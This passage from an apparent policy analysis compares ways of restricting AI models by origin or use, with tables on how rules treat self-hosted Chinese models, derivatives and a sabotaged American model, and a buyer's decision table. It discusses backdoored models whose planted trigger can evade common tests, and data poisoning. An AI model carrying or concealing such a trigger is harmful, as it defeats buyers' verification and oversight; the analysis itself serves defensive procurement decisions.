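Use-based limits depend on what a model can access and how much damage it could do. Fedasiuk, for example, proposes barring federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information from using models that process data on servers in China or accessible from there. This would bar DeepSeek's hosted service but allow self-hosted copies of its models, so it addresses spying and leaves sabotage to other measures. He would also require AI services to disclose where they process data, and set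 minimum safety scores for models that American cloud companies distribute.

The table shows how each approach would treat three models.

| Rule | Self-hosted Chinese model | Derivative of a Chinese model | Sabotaged American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by country | Barred, though private copies are hard to find | Depends on how the rule defines origin | Allowed |
| List of named firms | Barred only if its developer is listed | Barred if the rule covers derivatives, as the DeepSeek order does | Allowed unless its developer is listed |
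| Common tests | Allowed if it passes | Needs new tests, because further training can change its behavior | Allowed if the tests miss the trigger |
| Limits by use, for every country's models | Allowed for work where it can do little harm | Treated the same as any other model | Allowed, but can do less damage |

Only the last two rules reduce the danger from a sabotaged American model, and common tests do so only if they find the planted behavior. Limits by use work even when nobody finds it, but they also restrict harmless models, which may make an AI agent much less useful.

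### A decision table for buyers

A buyer can set limits based on how a model will be used and combine them with whatever verification is available. In the table below, a use has low sensitivity if people review the output and the model has no access to other systems, as with a tool that summarizes public reports. Medium sensitivity covers writing code or handling customer records with restricted permissions. High sensitivity covers running equipment or administering a critical network.

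A "trusted origin" is a country whose government has little reason to harm the buyer, so buyers in Ohio and Jakarta may have different trusted origins. The last column is still hypothetical for leading models, because proofs of training work only at a small scale.

| Sensitivity of use | Signed file only | Signed file, with independent tests of that exact file | Signed file and tests, with a provable training history |
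|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Choose on quality and price | Choose on quality and price | Choose on quality and price |
| Medium | Test before using, whatever the origin | Use with code review and restricted permissions; pay a little more for a trusted origin | Keep the same limits; origin matters less |
| High | Do not use | Require a trusted origin, and have people or separate software approve every action | Still prefer a trusted origin and keep the approvals, because the data could contain poison |
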